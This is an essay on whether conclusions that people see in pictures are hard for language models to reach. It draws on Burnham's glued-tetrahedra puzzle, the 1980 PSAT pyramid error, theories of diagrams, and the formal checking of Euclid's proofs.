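# Visual reasoning and symbolic proof: why conclusions seen in a picture may be hard for language models to reach

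## The hypothesis and an example

Diagrammatic reasoning means reaching a conclusion by inspecting or altering a picture, real or imagined, rather than only by deriving sentences from other sentences. It is common in mathematics, especially in geometry, which studies lengths, angles and shapes, and in topology, which studies properties that survive bending and stretching, such as whether a surface has a hole in it. A proof is an argument showing that a statement must be true if its assumptions are. A symbolic proof is written entirely in text and formulas, and each step follows from earlier ones by stated rules. People often see in a figure that something holds, and only then look for a symbolic proof.

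A language model is a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word, and it answers a question by producing these one after another. A text-only model takes in and produces only text, while a vision-language model can also take pictures as input. According to Singh, He and Linzen (2026) in *A failure of Imagination*, developers usually build a vision-language model by connecting a strong language model to an image encoder (a network that converts a picture into lists of numbers) and training the pair to answer questions about images. Both kinds of model can write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps usually consist of words and formulas, even in models that accept pictures.

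If people reach some mathematical conclusions by looking, and language models work mainly in text, then models may find those conclusions hard to reach, and may lag in geometry and topology as a result. Greg Burnham, who writes about AI and mathematics at the research organisation Epoch AI, suggested a version of this hypothesis after the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the strongest school-age mathematicians. One problem uses the fact that removing the points along one side of a triangular arrangement leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. A human solution covers this step in a sentence. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that experimental models from Google and OpenAI proved it with paragraphs of algebra. Burnham guessed that they had nothing like human spatial intuition.

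### Two tetrahedra

Earlier in 2025, Burnham had tried a far simpler example, which came from playing with Magna-Tiles, magnetic building tiles for children. He joined four triangles into a lopsided tetrahedron, a solid with four triangular faces, and looked at it from two angles without recognising it. When he built a second one and joined the two, he saw at once that they formed a square pyramid. *Shapes vs. Words*, a post on his personal blog, Lemmata, turns the episode into a three-sentence prompt for language models. Each tetrahedron has two equilateral faces with sides of length 1, and two 45-45-90 faces (right triangles with equal legs) whose legs have length 1. The model has to describe the solid formed by gluing two of these tetrahedra together along a right-triangle face.

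The solid formed by gluing these two tetrahedra together has five faces, a square and four equilateral triangles. A quick count gives six, because the tetrahedra have 8 faces between them and gluing hides one face of each. Two tetrahedra glued on a shared triangle normally do have six faces and form a triangular bipyramid, but here two of the six lie side by side in a single plane and form the square.

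We can confirm this with coordinates. Let the base have corners A = (0, 0, 0), B = (1, 0, 0), C = (1, 1, 0) and D = (0, 1, 0), and let the apex be P = (1/2, 1/2, √2/2). The distance from the apex to each corner is √(1/4 + 1/4 + 1/2) = 1, so the four sloping faces are equilateral. The vertical plane through B, D and P cuts the pyramid into two pieces. The piece with corners A, B, D and P is Burnham's tetrahedron, because its faces ABP and ADP are equilateral, ABD has a right angle at A, and BDP has sides 1, 1 and √2, so it has a right angle at P. The piece with corners C, B, D and P is its mirror image, and the two meet along BDP. The other two right triangles, ABD and CBD, both lie in the plane z = 0 and together make the base.

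More simply, the two right-triangle faces of each tetrahedron meet at 90°, because one lies in the floor and the other stands upright. Gluing puts two of these angles side by side along the edge BD. They add up to 180°, so the outer faces form a flat surface.

Burnham gave the prompt four times each to three then-leading models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini-high and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two OpenAI models failed every time, and Gemini succeeded once. Ten of the eleven wrong answers said the result was a triangular bipyramid, with six faces. The other, from o3, said it was another tetrahedron and explained the gluing in a way Burnham couldn't make sense of.

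Gemini's failures are interesting because much of the work in them was right. Like most models of the time, it tended to turn geometry into coordinates. A solver who does not yet know the answer might lay the shared triangle on the floor, with corners (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The remaining corner of each tetrahedron must then lie at distance 1 from all three, which forces x = y = 1/2 and z = ±√2/2, one corner above the floor and one below. These five points are correct, but the list doesn't look like a pyramid. Four of them satisfy x + y = 1, so they lie in one plane and form the square base, with the apex at the origin. Burnham reprints a wrong answer in which Gemini had correct coordinates, with four of the points in this same plane, and still answered six faces. The successful run was similar but included a check for merging faces.

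Burnham then tried a more leading question, asking how many faces the solid has, and Gemini got it right three times out of four. With four runs per wording, this could be luck. If the two wordings were equally good, the second would do this much better by chance about a quarter of the time. But the improvement fits Gemini's working, where the missing step was a question it did not address. Burnham wrote that he "wouldn't chalk this up to a fundamental limitation" because the model had the building blocks, and more training might teach it to combine them reliably.

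### Later runs, and an older mistake

Burnham repeated the test that summer, with ten runs per model, for Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*. Grok's developer, xAI, paid for the report, but Epoch kept editorial control.

| Model | Correct, first test (4 runs) | Correct, rerun (10 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini-high | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 3 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | 6 |

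Grok 4 used coordinates every time, and all four of its wrong answers were the six-faced bipyramid. Burnham took the result as a sign of care more than of spatial intuition. A second puzzle in the report gives that reading some support. It is a grade-school word problem about how many trucks, each able to carry 2,000 pounds, are needed to move 80 flagstones of 75 pounds each in one trip. The answer is four, because a truck holds only 26 whole stones and three trucks hold 78. Dividing the total weight by the capacity gives exactly three, which is wrong. On this question o4-mini-high scored 0 out of 10, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 3 and Grok 4 scored 10. Two of those three scores match the tetrahedra scores, and the order of the models is the same, although the flagstones call for no spatial imagination. Two puzzles and three models are thin evidence, but the pattern is what one would expect if the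 tetrahedra mostly tested whether a model checks an answer that looks obvious.

People make the same mistake. In autumn 1980 the Preliminary Scholastic Aptitude Test, which American high-school students take, showed a drawing of a regular tetrahedron and a square pyramid whose triangular faces were all equilateral and of equal size. Students had to say how many faces would remain exposed if a triangular face of one were placed against a triangular face of the other (reproduced in Futility Closet, 2009). The test makers expected seven, from 4 + 5 − 2. The right answer is five, because two pairs of the remaining faces each merge into a single flat face. Neighbouring faces of the tetrahedron meet at about 70.5° and neighbouring sloping faces of the pyramid at about 109.5°, and the two angles add up to exactly 180°.

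Daniel Lowen, a 17-year-old in Florida whose answer the testers had marked wrong, built a model to prove his case, according to Time's *Crumbling the Pyramids*. The Educational Testing Service, which ran the test, then changed almost 250,000 of some 830,000 scores, as The Harvard Crimson's *Student Finds Third PSAT Answer* reported. Wainer's *Pyramid Power* (1981) examined the answers of almost all those students and found that even detailed statistical analysis would not have exposed the wrong key. If the strongest students had mostly given Lowen's answer, five, the error would presumably have shown up in the data.

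So professional test writers looking at a drawing made the same error that o3 made from a verbal description. This makes the answer "six faces" weaker evidence that a model has no spatial imagination. It also makes Burnham's comparison between humans and models seem less even, since he held the solid in his hands, as Lowen did, while the models had only three sentences describing it.

Pictures can also settle the 1980 question without any cardboard. Futility Closet suggests imagining two of the square pyramids side by side on a table. The tetrahedron fits exactly into the gap between them, forming a smooth-sided tent. Anyone who pictures the tent can see that the faces are flush without computing any angles. The question doesn't mention a second pyramid, so the solver has to think of adding one. The hypothesis predicts that language models will struggle with this kind of step, which makes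 it a better illustration than the miscount.

The 2025 scores are also dated. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, several model generations after o3, with a record score on its index of mathematical ability. Reliance on coordinates had begun to decline as early as October 2025, when Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* found that the model used them much less in geometry. On Snap's *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs*, an 80-question benchmark of spatial reasoning in text, GPT-5.5 scored 93.8%. Nine of the sixteen models tested made no mistakes on the questions about relations and topology, but all sixteen failed two tasks that depend on telling left from right under a fixed convention. Snap's questions mostly specify the answer needed, such as a coordinate or a yes or no, whereas Burnham's original prompt left the solver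 to notice that something unusual had happened, so high scores on Snap's benchmark do not guarantee success on Burnham's problem. In May 2026, Burnham's impression in Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* was that visual and spatial reasoning still lagged behind reasoning in text but was improving fast.

### Four claims

The hypothesis runs together four claims that call for different tests:

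1. Pictures give away conclusions that text must derive.
2. Models misread the pictures that people show them.
3. Models reading text form no usable internal picture, meaning a representation that preserves the spatial layout of what the text describes.
4. As a result, models do worse at geometry and topology.

Any of these could hold without the others.

The claim that pictures can show conclusions a reader would have to work out from sentences is about pictures and sentences, not language models. Someone holding the pyramid can see that its base is flat (theorists of diagrams call this a free ride), while someone given the list of coordinates has to check whether four points share a plane. This doesn't by itself mean that a model is at a disadvantage, because the check takes one line of arithmetic and a model that always ran it would never miss the base.

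Burnham's puzzle cannot show whether models misread pictures, because his prompt contained no picture. A wrong answer about a picture doesn't show that a model misread it, either. The experiments in *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) had models transcribe drawings as well as answer questions about them, to separate errors in reading from errors in reasoning. Across all the models, 68% of the wrong answers came with an exact transcription of the drawing. A model may read a figure perfectly and then fail at the reasoning, and it may also read figures badly but do well on the same problems in words.

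Singh and colleagues distinguish weakly from strongly multimodal models. A weakly multimodal model can answer questions about an image, but given only words it behaves just like the text-only model it was built from. In a strongly multimodal model, training on images also changes how the model represents text, so it does better on geometry problems stated in words. The vision-language models in their main comparison, from the Qwen and Pixtral families, appeared to be weakly multimodal. A model may therefore be good at answering questions about images without forming an internal picture of a problem stated in words.

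*The Missing Root* (2026) gives a reason to expect language models to lack an internal picture. People seldom write down the elementary geometry of the world because their readers already know it, so a model trained on their writing rarely reads it. The paper also notes that blind people can master space, and that some people with no mental imagery reason about shapes perfectly well. The internal picture a model needs therefore doesn't have to be visual, but it has to keep track of where things are, and the model has to use it. Singh and colleagues cite experiments by Lepori and colleagues in which language models encoded a layout but largely failed to use it.

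The last claim includes both a deficit and its cause. Whether there is a deficit depends on the comparison. A model might outscore nearly every human at geometry and still be weaker there than at algebra, or weaker on a problem in words than on the same problem with a figure. Of these three comparisons, only the last comes close to isolating the effect of the picture. A model could also fail for different reasons: because it lacks an internal picture, because its training included little geometry, or because, like the test writers of 1980, it took the usual count for granted. Even a model that fits the first three claims might show no deficit if it can reach the same conclusions by calculation with a feasible amount of computation.

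## What a picture gives that a text must derive

Researchers studied the claim that pictures show conclusions a reader must derive from text long before language models existed. In *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (1987), Jill Larkin and Herbert Simon made this claim precise. They modelled a person solving problems on paper as a program, and compared how much work a problem takes when the paper holds sentences and when it holds a diagram.

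### The same information, different work

Two representations are informationally equivalent if a solver could construct either one from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, any inference that is quick and easy from one is also quick and easy from the other. How quick an inference is depends on the solver, because a representation is useless without a procedure for reading it.

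Larkin and Simon defined a sentential representation as a list, in which each item is next to only the items before and after it. A diagrammatic representation stores each item by its location in a plane, so a solver who attends to one location has access to everything stored there. With either representation, the solver searches for the facts that a rule needs, recognises that they fit the rule, and infers something new from them.

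Their first example has three pulleys, two weights and some ropes. If the first weight is 1, the second must be 5 for the system to balance, and working this out takes seven inferences. Working down the list of facts, the solver has to check 138 items. Many of the checks come from rules such as "if a weight hangs from only one rope, that rope carries the whole weight", since the solver has to go through the entire list to make sure there is no second rope. With the facts filed by location, the solver makes the same seven inferences with almost no search, because the next fact needed is at the current location or a neighbouring one.

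The second example is a proof from school geometry. Two lines cross a pair of parallel lines and meet at a point between them, and one cuts in half the part of the other that lies between the parallels. The task is to prove that the two triangles this forms are congruent, meaning the same in shape and size. The written problem doesn't list the triangles' corners, sides and angles, so the rules of geometry can't be applied to them. Larkin and Simon therefore wrote "perceptual" rules that add whatever an educated person would see at once in the drawing. Their program began with 15 items, and the perceptual rules added 78 more, while the rules of geometry added only 10.

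So the program mostly had to work out things that a person sees by looking. But Larkin and Simon assumed, without measuring it, that people see those 78 items with essentially no effort. They also thought that a diagram helps only people who have learned to use it. Everyone can see which squares of a chessboard are empty, but it takes a practised player to see an open file, a clear run of squares from one side towards the other. They thought the same was true of symbols, so a logician who reads "A" and "if A then B" may simply see B.

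### Free rides

Atsushi Shimojima, a logician who works on diagrams, calls these effortless conclusions free rides. Shimojima's 2004 survey, *Inferential and Expressive Capacities of Graphical Representations*, defines a system as having this property when expressing some set of facts in it always also expresses a further fact that follows from them.

We can count the free rides in a simple case. Suppose six points, A to F, lie in that order from left to right on a line. Five sentences fix the order (A is left of B, B is left of C, and so on up to F). Six points make 15 pairs, and a drawing shows which point is on the left in every pair. Someone who has only the sentences must derive the other 10 facts, using the rule that if X is left of Y and Y is left of Z, then X is left of Z. For n points, n − 1 sentences leave (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 facts to derive, which is 4,851 for a hundred points.

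Shimojima's *Sketching Formal Semantics of Graphical Meaning Derivation* gives a similar example. Five runners' names are written in a row, and the only convention is that the name in the nth position belongs to the runner who came nth. Yet a reader can see at a glance that Ken finished later than Jon, or that two people came in between Jon and Ron. This works because the order of the names and the order of the runners obey matching laws. If name A is to the right of B, and B is to the right of C, then A is to the right of C, and the same holds for "finished later than".

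However, a row of names is also text, and the phrase "in order, A, B, C, D, E, F" contains all 15 facts about the six points. The saving comes from arranging the names in order along a line, which writing can do as well as drawing. Language models receive their input as an ordered sequence, so they are least likely to miss this kind of free ride. But most figures in geometry and topology use two or more dimensions, which a string of words cannot readily reproduce.

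In *What Makes an Effective Representation of Information*, Stapleton, Jamnik and Shimojima consider three sets, where nothing is in both P and Q, and everything in R is in P. An Euler diagram draws each set as a closed curve, with R inside P and P apart from Q. The drawing then also shows that R and Q have nothing in common, which someone reading the two facts as formulas has to infer. They prove that Euler diagrams have many such advantages over the notation of set theory, but they don't claim a sharp division between diagrams and sentences. Some diagrammatic notations express one fact at a time, as most sentences do.

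### What Euclid takes from the figure

A drawing is more reliable evidence for some claims than for others. In *The Euclidean Diagram*, the philosopher Kenneth Manders sorts the claims in Euclid's *Elements*, the Greek geometry textbook of about 300 BC, into two kinds. Exact claims are about equality and proportion, such as that two sides have the same length or that an angle is a right angle. Co-exact claims are about containment and contact, such as that a point lies inside a circle or that two lines cross. If we redraw a figure slightly inaccurately, the equal sides stop being equal and the right angle becomes, say, 89°, but the point is still inside the circle and the lines still cross.

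Euclid's practice fits this division. He asserts an exact claim only if it follows from something already in the text of the proof, but he may assert a co-exact claim because the figure shows it. In his first proposition, for instance, he relies on the figure to show that two circles cross. This policy is sensible because no one can tell by eye whether an angle in a hand-drawn figure is 90° or 89.99°.

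Two faces of Burnham's pyramid must lie in exactly the same plane to count as one. If the angle where they join were half a degree off, the solid would have six faces but look much the same on the table. Burnham saw a flat base and was right, but by Euclid's standard its appearance would not have been enough, and the coordinates settle the question. The example that motivated the hypothesis therefore still needs a calculation to prove what looking suggests.

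Błaszczyk and Petiurenko (2022) criticize Manders's division in *On diagrams accompanying reductio ad absurdum proofs in Euclid’s Elements book I*. They describe a geometry in which lines are straight and angles can be equal as usual, but Euclid's postulate about parallel lines fails. Some lines that would have to meet in Euclid's geometry do not meet there. A figure cannot settle whether these lines meet, even though meeting seems to be a co-exact property.

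### A proof that every triangle is isosceles

Even co-exact facts read from a drawing can be false if the drawing is inaccurate. A well-known false proof concludes that every triangle has two equal sides. In any triangle ABC, let O be the point where the bisector of angle A meets the perpendicular bisector of BC. (If these lines don't meet in a single point, AB and AC are already equal.) In the proof's sketch, O lies inside the triangle, and perpendiculars from O meet AB at F and AC at E.

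1. Triangles AFO and AEO have equal angles at A, a right angle each, and the side AO in common. They are congruent, so AF = AE and OF = OE.
2. O is on the line through the midpoint of BC at right angles to it, so O is equally far from B and C: OB = OC.
3. Triangles OFB and OEC each have a right angle, with OF = OE and OB = OC. They are congruent, so FB = EC.
4. AB = AF + FB and AC = AE + EC, so AB = AC.

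The first three steps are correct for every triangle. The fault appears in a triangle with A = (0, 0), B = (8, 0) and C = (0, 6), whose sides AB and AC are 8 and 6. The two lines meet at O = (7, 7), outside the triangle. The perpendiculars from O meet the lines AB and AC at F = (7, 0) and E = (0, 7). As in the proof, AF = AE = 7 and FB = EC = 1. But F lies between A and B, while E lies beyond C, so AB is 7 + 1 and AC is 7 − 1. The last step is wrong because it adds EC to AE instead of subtracting it.

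The same thing happens in every triangle in which AB and AC differ. O always lies on the circle through A, B and C, on the far side of BC from A. The four-sided figure ABOC therefore has all its corners on the circle, so its opposite angles ABO and ACO add up to 180°. Unless both are right angles, one is acute and the other obtuse. The perpendicular from O to a side lands within that side if the angle there is acute, and beyond its end if the angle is obtuse.

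Marcus Giaquinto mentions this proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Visual Thinking in Mathematics* (2015) and traces the error to placing O inside the triangle. Moving O outside is not enough, though. If both perpendiculars are drawn landing beyond the ends of the sides, then AB = AF − FB and AC = AE − EC, and the two sides still come out equal. The figure must also show the points on each line in the correct order.

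Order is co-exact, so Euclid does take this sort of fact from figures. Manders answers that the practice works only when the construction controls the diagram. A careful ruler-and-compass drawing puts O in the right place, but a freehand sketch may not. With coordinates, the mistake shows up as soon as anyone puts in numbers, so Gemini's habit of using them, which looked like a weakness in its work on the tetrahedra, would be an advantage here.

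Giaquinto thinks such mistakes are rare and that a little care usually prevents them. He worries more about over-generalising. A sentence can mention a triangle without saying whether it has an obtuse angle, but a drawing has to show whether it does, and a reader may rely on that detail without noticing. Shimojima's survey calls this specificity and treats it as a counterpart of the free ride, because the drawing has to show facts that do not follow from those given.

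Good mathematicians have made mistakes of this sort. In 1813 Augustin-Louis Cauchy tried to prove that if all but one of the sides of a convex polygon (one with no dents) keep their lengths, and some of its angles open wider, the remaining side must grow. Cauchy opened the angles one at a time, but opening a single angle of a trapezoid can put a dent in it, and then his argument no longer applies.

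### Whether a picture can be part of a proof

These failures are one reason philosophers disagree about pictures in proofs. James Robert Brown holds that a picture alone is sometimes enough. His main example is the intermediate value theorem, which says that a continuous function that is negative at one end of an interval and positive at the other is zero somewhere in between. On a graph, an unbroken line goes from below the axis to above it, and Brown says the picture alone makes us certain that it crosses. Neil Tennant, by contrast, wrote in 1986 that a proof is "a syntactic object consisting only of sentences", in which a diagram has no proper place. Even Roger Nelsen, who edited the collection *Proofs without Words*, wrote in it that proofs without words "are not really proofs".

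Giaquinto argues against Brown with the function x² − 2 between 0 and 2. Its graph rises from −2 to 2 and crosses the axis at √2. If the only numbers were fractions, the graph would look exactly the same, because there are fractions as close as we like to every point. But the function would never be zero, because no fraction has a square of exactly 2. Since the picture is the same whether the theorem is true or false, the proof has to use some property that the real numbers have and the fractions lack.

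Giaquinto rejects Tennant's view as well. Logicians have built formal systems whose steps are diagrams and have proved that the rules never lead from truth to falsehood. Giaquinto also gives an informal example from topology, the trefoil, which is the simplest real knot in a closed loop of string. A flat drawing of a knot has a break in the lower strand at each crossing, and these breaks divide the drawing into arcs. A drawing is colourable if we can give each arc one of three colours so that at least two colours appear and, at every crossing, the three arcs that meet there are all the same colour or all different. If one drawing of a knot is colourable, so is every other drawing of the same knot, however we pull the string. A plain loop drawn without crossings has only one arc, so it can't have two colours. The usual drawing of the trefoil has three arcs, which all meet at each crossing,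 so we can colour it by giving each arc its own colour. Pulling the string therefore can't turn a trefoil into a plain loop.

Giaquinto says that nobody could replace the step of looking at the crossings without changing the proof. But a solver who only wants the conclusion can use a different proof. The solver can label the arcs a, b and c, write down that all three meet at each crossing, and do the check in three short lines of text. Some proofs may need pictures even if every theorem can be proved without them.

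The hypothesis about language models is more about finding results than proving them, and Giaquinto suspects that visual thinking may matter more for discovery than for proof. Suppose two positive numbers x and y have a fixed product k, and we want the smallest possible sum. The curve xy = k seems to touch the straight line x + y = 2√k at one point, where x and y both equal √k, and to lie above it everywhere else. This suggests that the smallest sum is 2√k but doesn't prove it, because the curve might dip below the line near that point over a stretch too small to see. But it gives us something to prove, and the algebra is short. The square of √x − √y is never negative, and expanding it gives x + y ≥ 2√(xy). A solver working only in symbols could write the same algebra, but would need some other reason to think of it.

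### From diagrams to language models

We need several premises to conclude from this that language models will have difficulty. The first two are that diagrams make explicit some facts that sentences leave implicit, and that deriving those facts from the sentences takes work. The next two are that people avoid this work because they can see the facts with almost no effort, and that language models have no equally easy substitute. The last is that the extra work is enough to make models fail, not just slow them down.

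The premise about diagrams and sentences is secure. So is the premise about work, at least for sentences like the five about the points on a line. The premise about eyes is plausible for small, accurate figures and for co-exact facts, but weaker for exact facts, as the miscount in the 1980 test shows.

We can, however, encode any finite diagram as text. Larkin and Simon's "diagrams" were lists of symbols with a location attached to each item, and they eliminated nearly all of the 138 checks in the pulley problem, though the solver never saw a picture. Similarly, if we number the six points on a line from 1 to 6, each of the 15 facts about their order takes a single comparison rather than a chain of reasoning. So no mathematical conclusion is out of reach merely because a model takes in only text.

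Encoding, however, requires someone to choose the numbers, and specific numbers bring back the risk of over-generalising unless the solver uses letters instead. Someone also has to work out what to calculate from them. Gemini miscounted the faces of Burnham's solid even with correct coordinates.

The extra work that Larkin and Simon measured may also matter little for a machine. A computer can easily make the 138 checks that a person would find tedious. Most language models are transformers, which can weigh all the earlier text at once when they produce the next word. They don't have to read down a list item by item, so the work of searching may largely disappear. A model would still have to make implicit facts explicit, but 78 extra facts would be a modest addition to a chain of thought that can run to many thousands of words. Larkin and Simon also thought that experts learn through practice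 to turn long derivations into single steps, and a model trained on enough geometry might do the same in text.

The objection is weaker for crowded figures, because the number of implicit facts grows quickly. Ten lines in a plane, with no two parallel and no three through the same point, meet in 45 points and form 120 triangles. Twenty lines form 1,140. A computer can still list them all easily, but it is harder to pick out the triangle that matters or to think of an auxiliary construction, a line or point that isn't in the problem. People often say that a figure helps them most with these steps, but Larkin and Simon's numbers don't measure this benefit, because both their examples already included everything the proof needed. The theory therefore shows only that reasoning from sentences can take more work than reasoning from a diagram, which is less than the hypothesis needs. Experiments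 that give language models the same problem with and without a diagram test more directly whether the extra work makes them fail.

### Mathematicians who cannot see

The experience of blind mathematicians suggests that reaching conclusions in geometry does not require vision. Emmanuel Giroux, a geometer who has been blind since the age of eleven, told Allyn Jackson for *The World of Blind Mathematicians*, a 2002 article in the Notices of the American Mathematical Society, that most blind mathematicians have worked in geometry. He explained that long calculations are hard to follow in Braille, while in geometry "the information is very concentrated" and a person can hold it in mind. What he holds in mind may not be pictures, since he described them as a way of representing mathematical objects and not a way of thinking about them.

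Bernard Morin, who was completely blind by the age of six, worked out how to turn a sphere inside out, letting the surface pass through itself but never creasing it. He made clay models of the stages so that a sighted colleague could draw them on the blackboard. Louis Antoine lost his sight at 29, in the First World War, and then took up topology. He set out to prove that every sphere in space, however distorted, can be straightened into a round one by a continuous transformation of the whole space. Instead he found that a strange set of points, now known as Antoine's necklace, leads to a sphere that cannot be straightened. When Morin asked what this sphere looked like, Antoine said he could not visualise it, so he had reached his conclusion without a picture of the shape.

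These cases are weaker evidence than they may seem, because all of these people could once see. The topologist Lev Pontryagin lost his sight at fourteen, and Morin kept vivid visual memories from childhood. Jackson does mention people who were blind from infancy, such as Nicholas Saunderson, but Saunderson's known work was in arithmetic and algebra. Abraham Nemeth was blind from birth and taught mathematics at a university, as he recalls in *Teaching Mathematics as a Blind Person* (Nemeth, 1996). Jackson describes none of the geometers and topologists in the article as blind from birth.

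In *On the role of visual experience in mathematical development*, Amalric, Denghien and Dehaene (2018) scanned the brains of three blind professional mathematicians while they judged whether spoken mathematical statements were true. They concluded that the brain networks for advanced mathematics can develop without visual experience. They also found extra activity in the occipital cortex, which normally handles vision. The mathematicians might have been forming mental images, or the region might have taken on a new function. With three participants, only one of them blind from birth, the study shows that such development is possible but not that it is usual.

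Studies comparing blind and sighted people on ordinary spatial tasks have had mixed results. According to *Adults’ spatial scaling of tactile maps* (2024), earlier research has typically found that people blind from birth or early childhood do about as well as sighted people, and that they tend to rely on words or the feel of movement where sighted people visualise. But *Early visual experience influences haptic cross-sectioning ability* (2026) found that early-blind people did worse at a task closer to geometry, feeling a solid and choosing the shape of a slice through it. The researchers think the difficulty lay in getting from the solid to the slice, and doubt that the participants had trouble recognising the solids.

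Blind people also have a body that moves among objects, which a text-only model lacks. Morin thought that touch, more than sight, was the source of spatial imagination: "You act on objects with your hands, not with your eyes." Blind mathematicians are therefore good evidence that spatial reasoning need not be visual, but much weaker evidence that a solver could learn it from text alone. The nearest human parallel to a text-only model may be early-blind people who solve spatial problems in words. Even they learned what "left" and "inside" mean by moving around and handling things.

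## What picture arguments cost when written out in full

A proof written for a computer to check can't rely on visual experience. Anything it uses about "left" or "inside" has to be in the text or follow from it by a stated rule. When mathematicians rewrite a picture argument this way, which is called formalising it, the result shows how much text a look at the figure can replace.

Lean, Coq and HOL Light are proof checkers. The user writes the definitions, theorem and proof in a formal language, and the program confirms that every step follows from the axioms or from theorems it has already checked. A reader who trusts the program doesn't need to read the proof, but *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (Zhang, Delaval and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person must still judge whether the formal statement means the same as the original theorem. As *Calabi-Yau at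 50* (2026) explains, a Lean user who can't yet prove a step can type "sorry" and carry on, but the proof isn't finished until every "sorry" has been replaced with a proof.

### Two circles that might not meet

The first proposition of Euclid's *Elements* shows how to construct an equilateral triangle. Given two points A and B, draw a circle centered at A that passes through B, and another centered at B that passes through A. Let C be a point where the circles cross. AC and BC are radii of the two circles, so both are as long as AB, and triangle ABC is equilateral.

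The circles cross in the figure, but Euclid has no axiom stating that they do. Suppose A is at (0, 0) and B at (1, 0). A point (x, y) on both circles satisfies x² + y² = 1 and (x − 1)² + y² = 1. Subtracting one equation from the other gives x = 1/2, so y² = 3/4, and the circles cross at (1/2, √3/2) and (1/2, −√3/2).

If the plane contains only the points whose coordinates are both fractions, we can still join two points with a line, extend the line, and draw a circle around one point through another, and two lines that aren't parallel still meet. The figure looks the same, just as Giaquinto's graph of x² − 2 did when the only numbers were fractions. But √3 is not a fraction, so the two circles pass through each other without sharing a point, and Euclid's point C does not exist. Although crossing is a co-exact property, the axioms still have to guarantee it.

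*Proof-checking Euclid* (Beeson, Narboux and Wiedijk, 2017) fills the gap with an extra axiom: if a circle has one point inside another circle and one point outside it, the two circles have a point in common. The circle around A passes through B, which is the centre of the other circle and so inside it, and through (−1, 0), which is 2 away from B and so outside it. By the axiom, the circles meet. The axiom is false in the plane of fractions, so adopting it rules that plane out.

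Beeson and colleagues found a second gap in the same proof. Euclid never shows that A, B and C are not all on one line. If they were, one would lie between the other two, and the three distances couldn't be equal, because a part is shorter than the whole. The argument is easy, but a proof checker can't verify that ABC is a triangle without it.

Their Coq proof of this proposition, as reprinted in *Autoformalizing Euclidean Geometry* (Murphy, Yang and colleagues, 2024), states 44 facts. Ten lead up to the crossing of the circles, and 21 are used to show that the three points are not in line. Only the other 13 cover the steps that Euclid wrote out. The proportions are similar to those in Larkin and Simon's program, where "perceptual" rules added far more items than the rules of geometry did.

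### Rules for reading a diagram

Much of this extra text is routine, so a program may be able to supply it. Avigad, Dean and Mumma (2008) took a step towards this in *A formal system for Euclid's Elements* by writing down exactly what Euclid allows a reader to take from a figure. In their system, called E, a diagram is a list of facts, such as "b is between a and c" or "a and b are on the same side of line L", rather than a drawing.

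In E, construction rules add new points, lines and circles. Diagram rules derive further facts about position, metric rules handle equal and unequal lengths, angles and areas, and transfer rules connect the two kinds of fact. One transfer rule states that if b is between a and c, then the lengths ab and bc add up to ac. Euclid's first proposition relies on the diagram rule that two circles cross if each has a point that lies inside the other. The circles around a and b each pass through the other's centre, so the rule applies. The proof in E is six lines long and reads much like Euclid's. A separate short argument, which goes through the possible positions of the crossing point c, is still needed to show that a, b and c are not in line.

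The hard part was deciding what a reader may infer from a figure without giving a reason. Suppose c and d lie on opposite sides of the line through a and b, and the line through c and d crosses it at e. In a typical drawing, e is between c and d, and also between a and b. The first follows from the description, but the second doesn't, because e could be anywhere on the line through a and b. Avigad and colleagues informally tried the exercise on friends and relatives who weren't mathematicians, and found that the expected answers were by no means obvious to them. So readers learn at least some of the inferences that seem to come from just looking at Euclid's figures.

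E lets a reader draw any conclusion that follows from chaining its diagram rules together without splitting the argument into cases. A computer can find these conclusions in time that grows only as a power of the number of points, lines and circles. The size of that power matters, because ten points already give about a thousand possible statements that one point lies between two others. If case splits are allowed, even a simplified version of the problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the figures grow.

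Avigad and colleagues also proved that E's theorems are true of ruler-and-compass constructions, and that E can prove every true statement it can express. For this part of geometry, a finite list of written rules can therefore do everything the figures do. But E checks a proof after somebody has chosen what to draw. Avigad and colleagues write that they did not address how a system might find the construction. If the hypothesis is right, language models should find this kind of step hard.

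### Checking the whole of Book I

Beeson and colleagues needed 235 theorems to formalise all 48 propositions of the first book of the *Elements*. About seventy of the theorems are preliminaries on matters such as the order of points on a line. Euclid left out proofs that points exist, that they are distinct, that they don't all lie on one line, that two are on the same side of a line, or that one is between two others. He had no axioms for proving the last of these.

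Some of the gaps were more serious. To cut an angle in half, Euclid marks off equal lengths along its two sides, builds an equilateral triangle on the line joining the marks, and connects the tip of that triangle to the corner of the angle. But if the angle is 60° and the triangle is built on the same side of the line as the corner, its tip is the corner, and there is no line to draw. The figure always shows the triangle on the other side. Beeson and colleagues call this proof "fatally flawed" and replace it with a different one. They also had to prove the first dozen or so propositions in a new order, because some of Euclid's early proofs use facts that Beeson and colleagues could prove only later.

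Avigad and colleagues judge the same proof less harshly, and think Euclid should have said "a few more words". Part of the disagreement comes from the axioms. E works in a plane, and a small strengthening of the first proposition lets the user choose which side of the line the triangle is on. Beeson and colleagues noticed that Euclid's axioms don't require figures to lie in a plane, so his circles could be spheres, which can meet in infinitely many points. Euclid's figures led him to leave out a good deal of proof, but all 48 propositions in Book I are true.

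### LeanEuclid

Murphy and colleagues built LeanEuclid, a version of E in Lean. It contains 173 theorems with proofs, 48 from Euclid and 125 from a collection of textbook-style problems. The user, or a language model, writes only the steps that Euclid would have put into words. When a step relies on a fact from the figure, LeanEuclid sends it to an SMT solver, a program that tests whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all hold at once. To prove that two circles cross, it gives the solver E's rules, the facts so far, and the claim that the circles do not cross. If these contradict each other, the circles cross.

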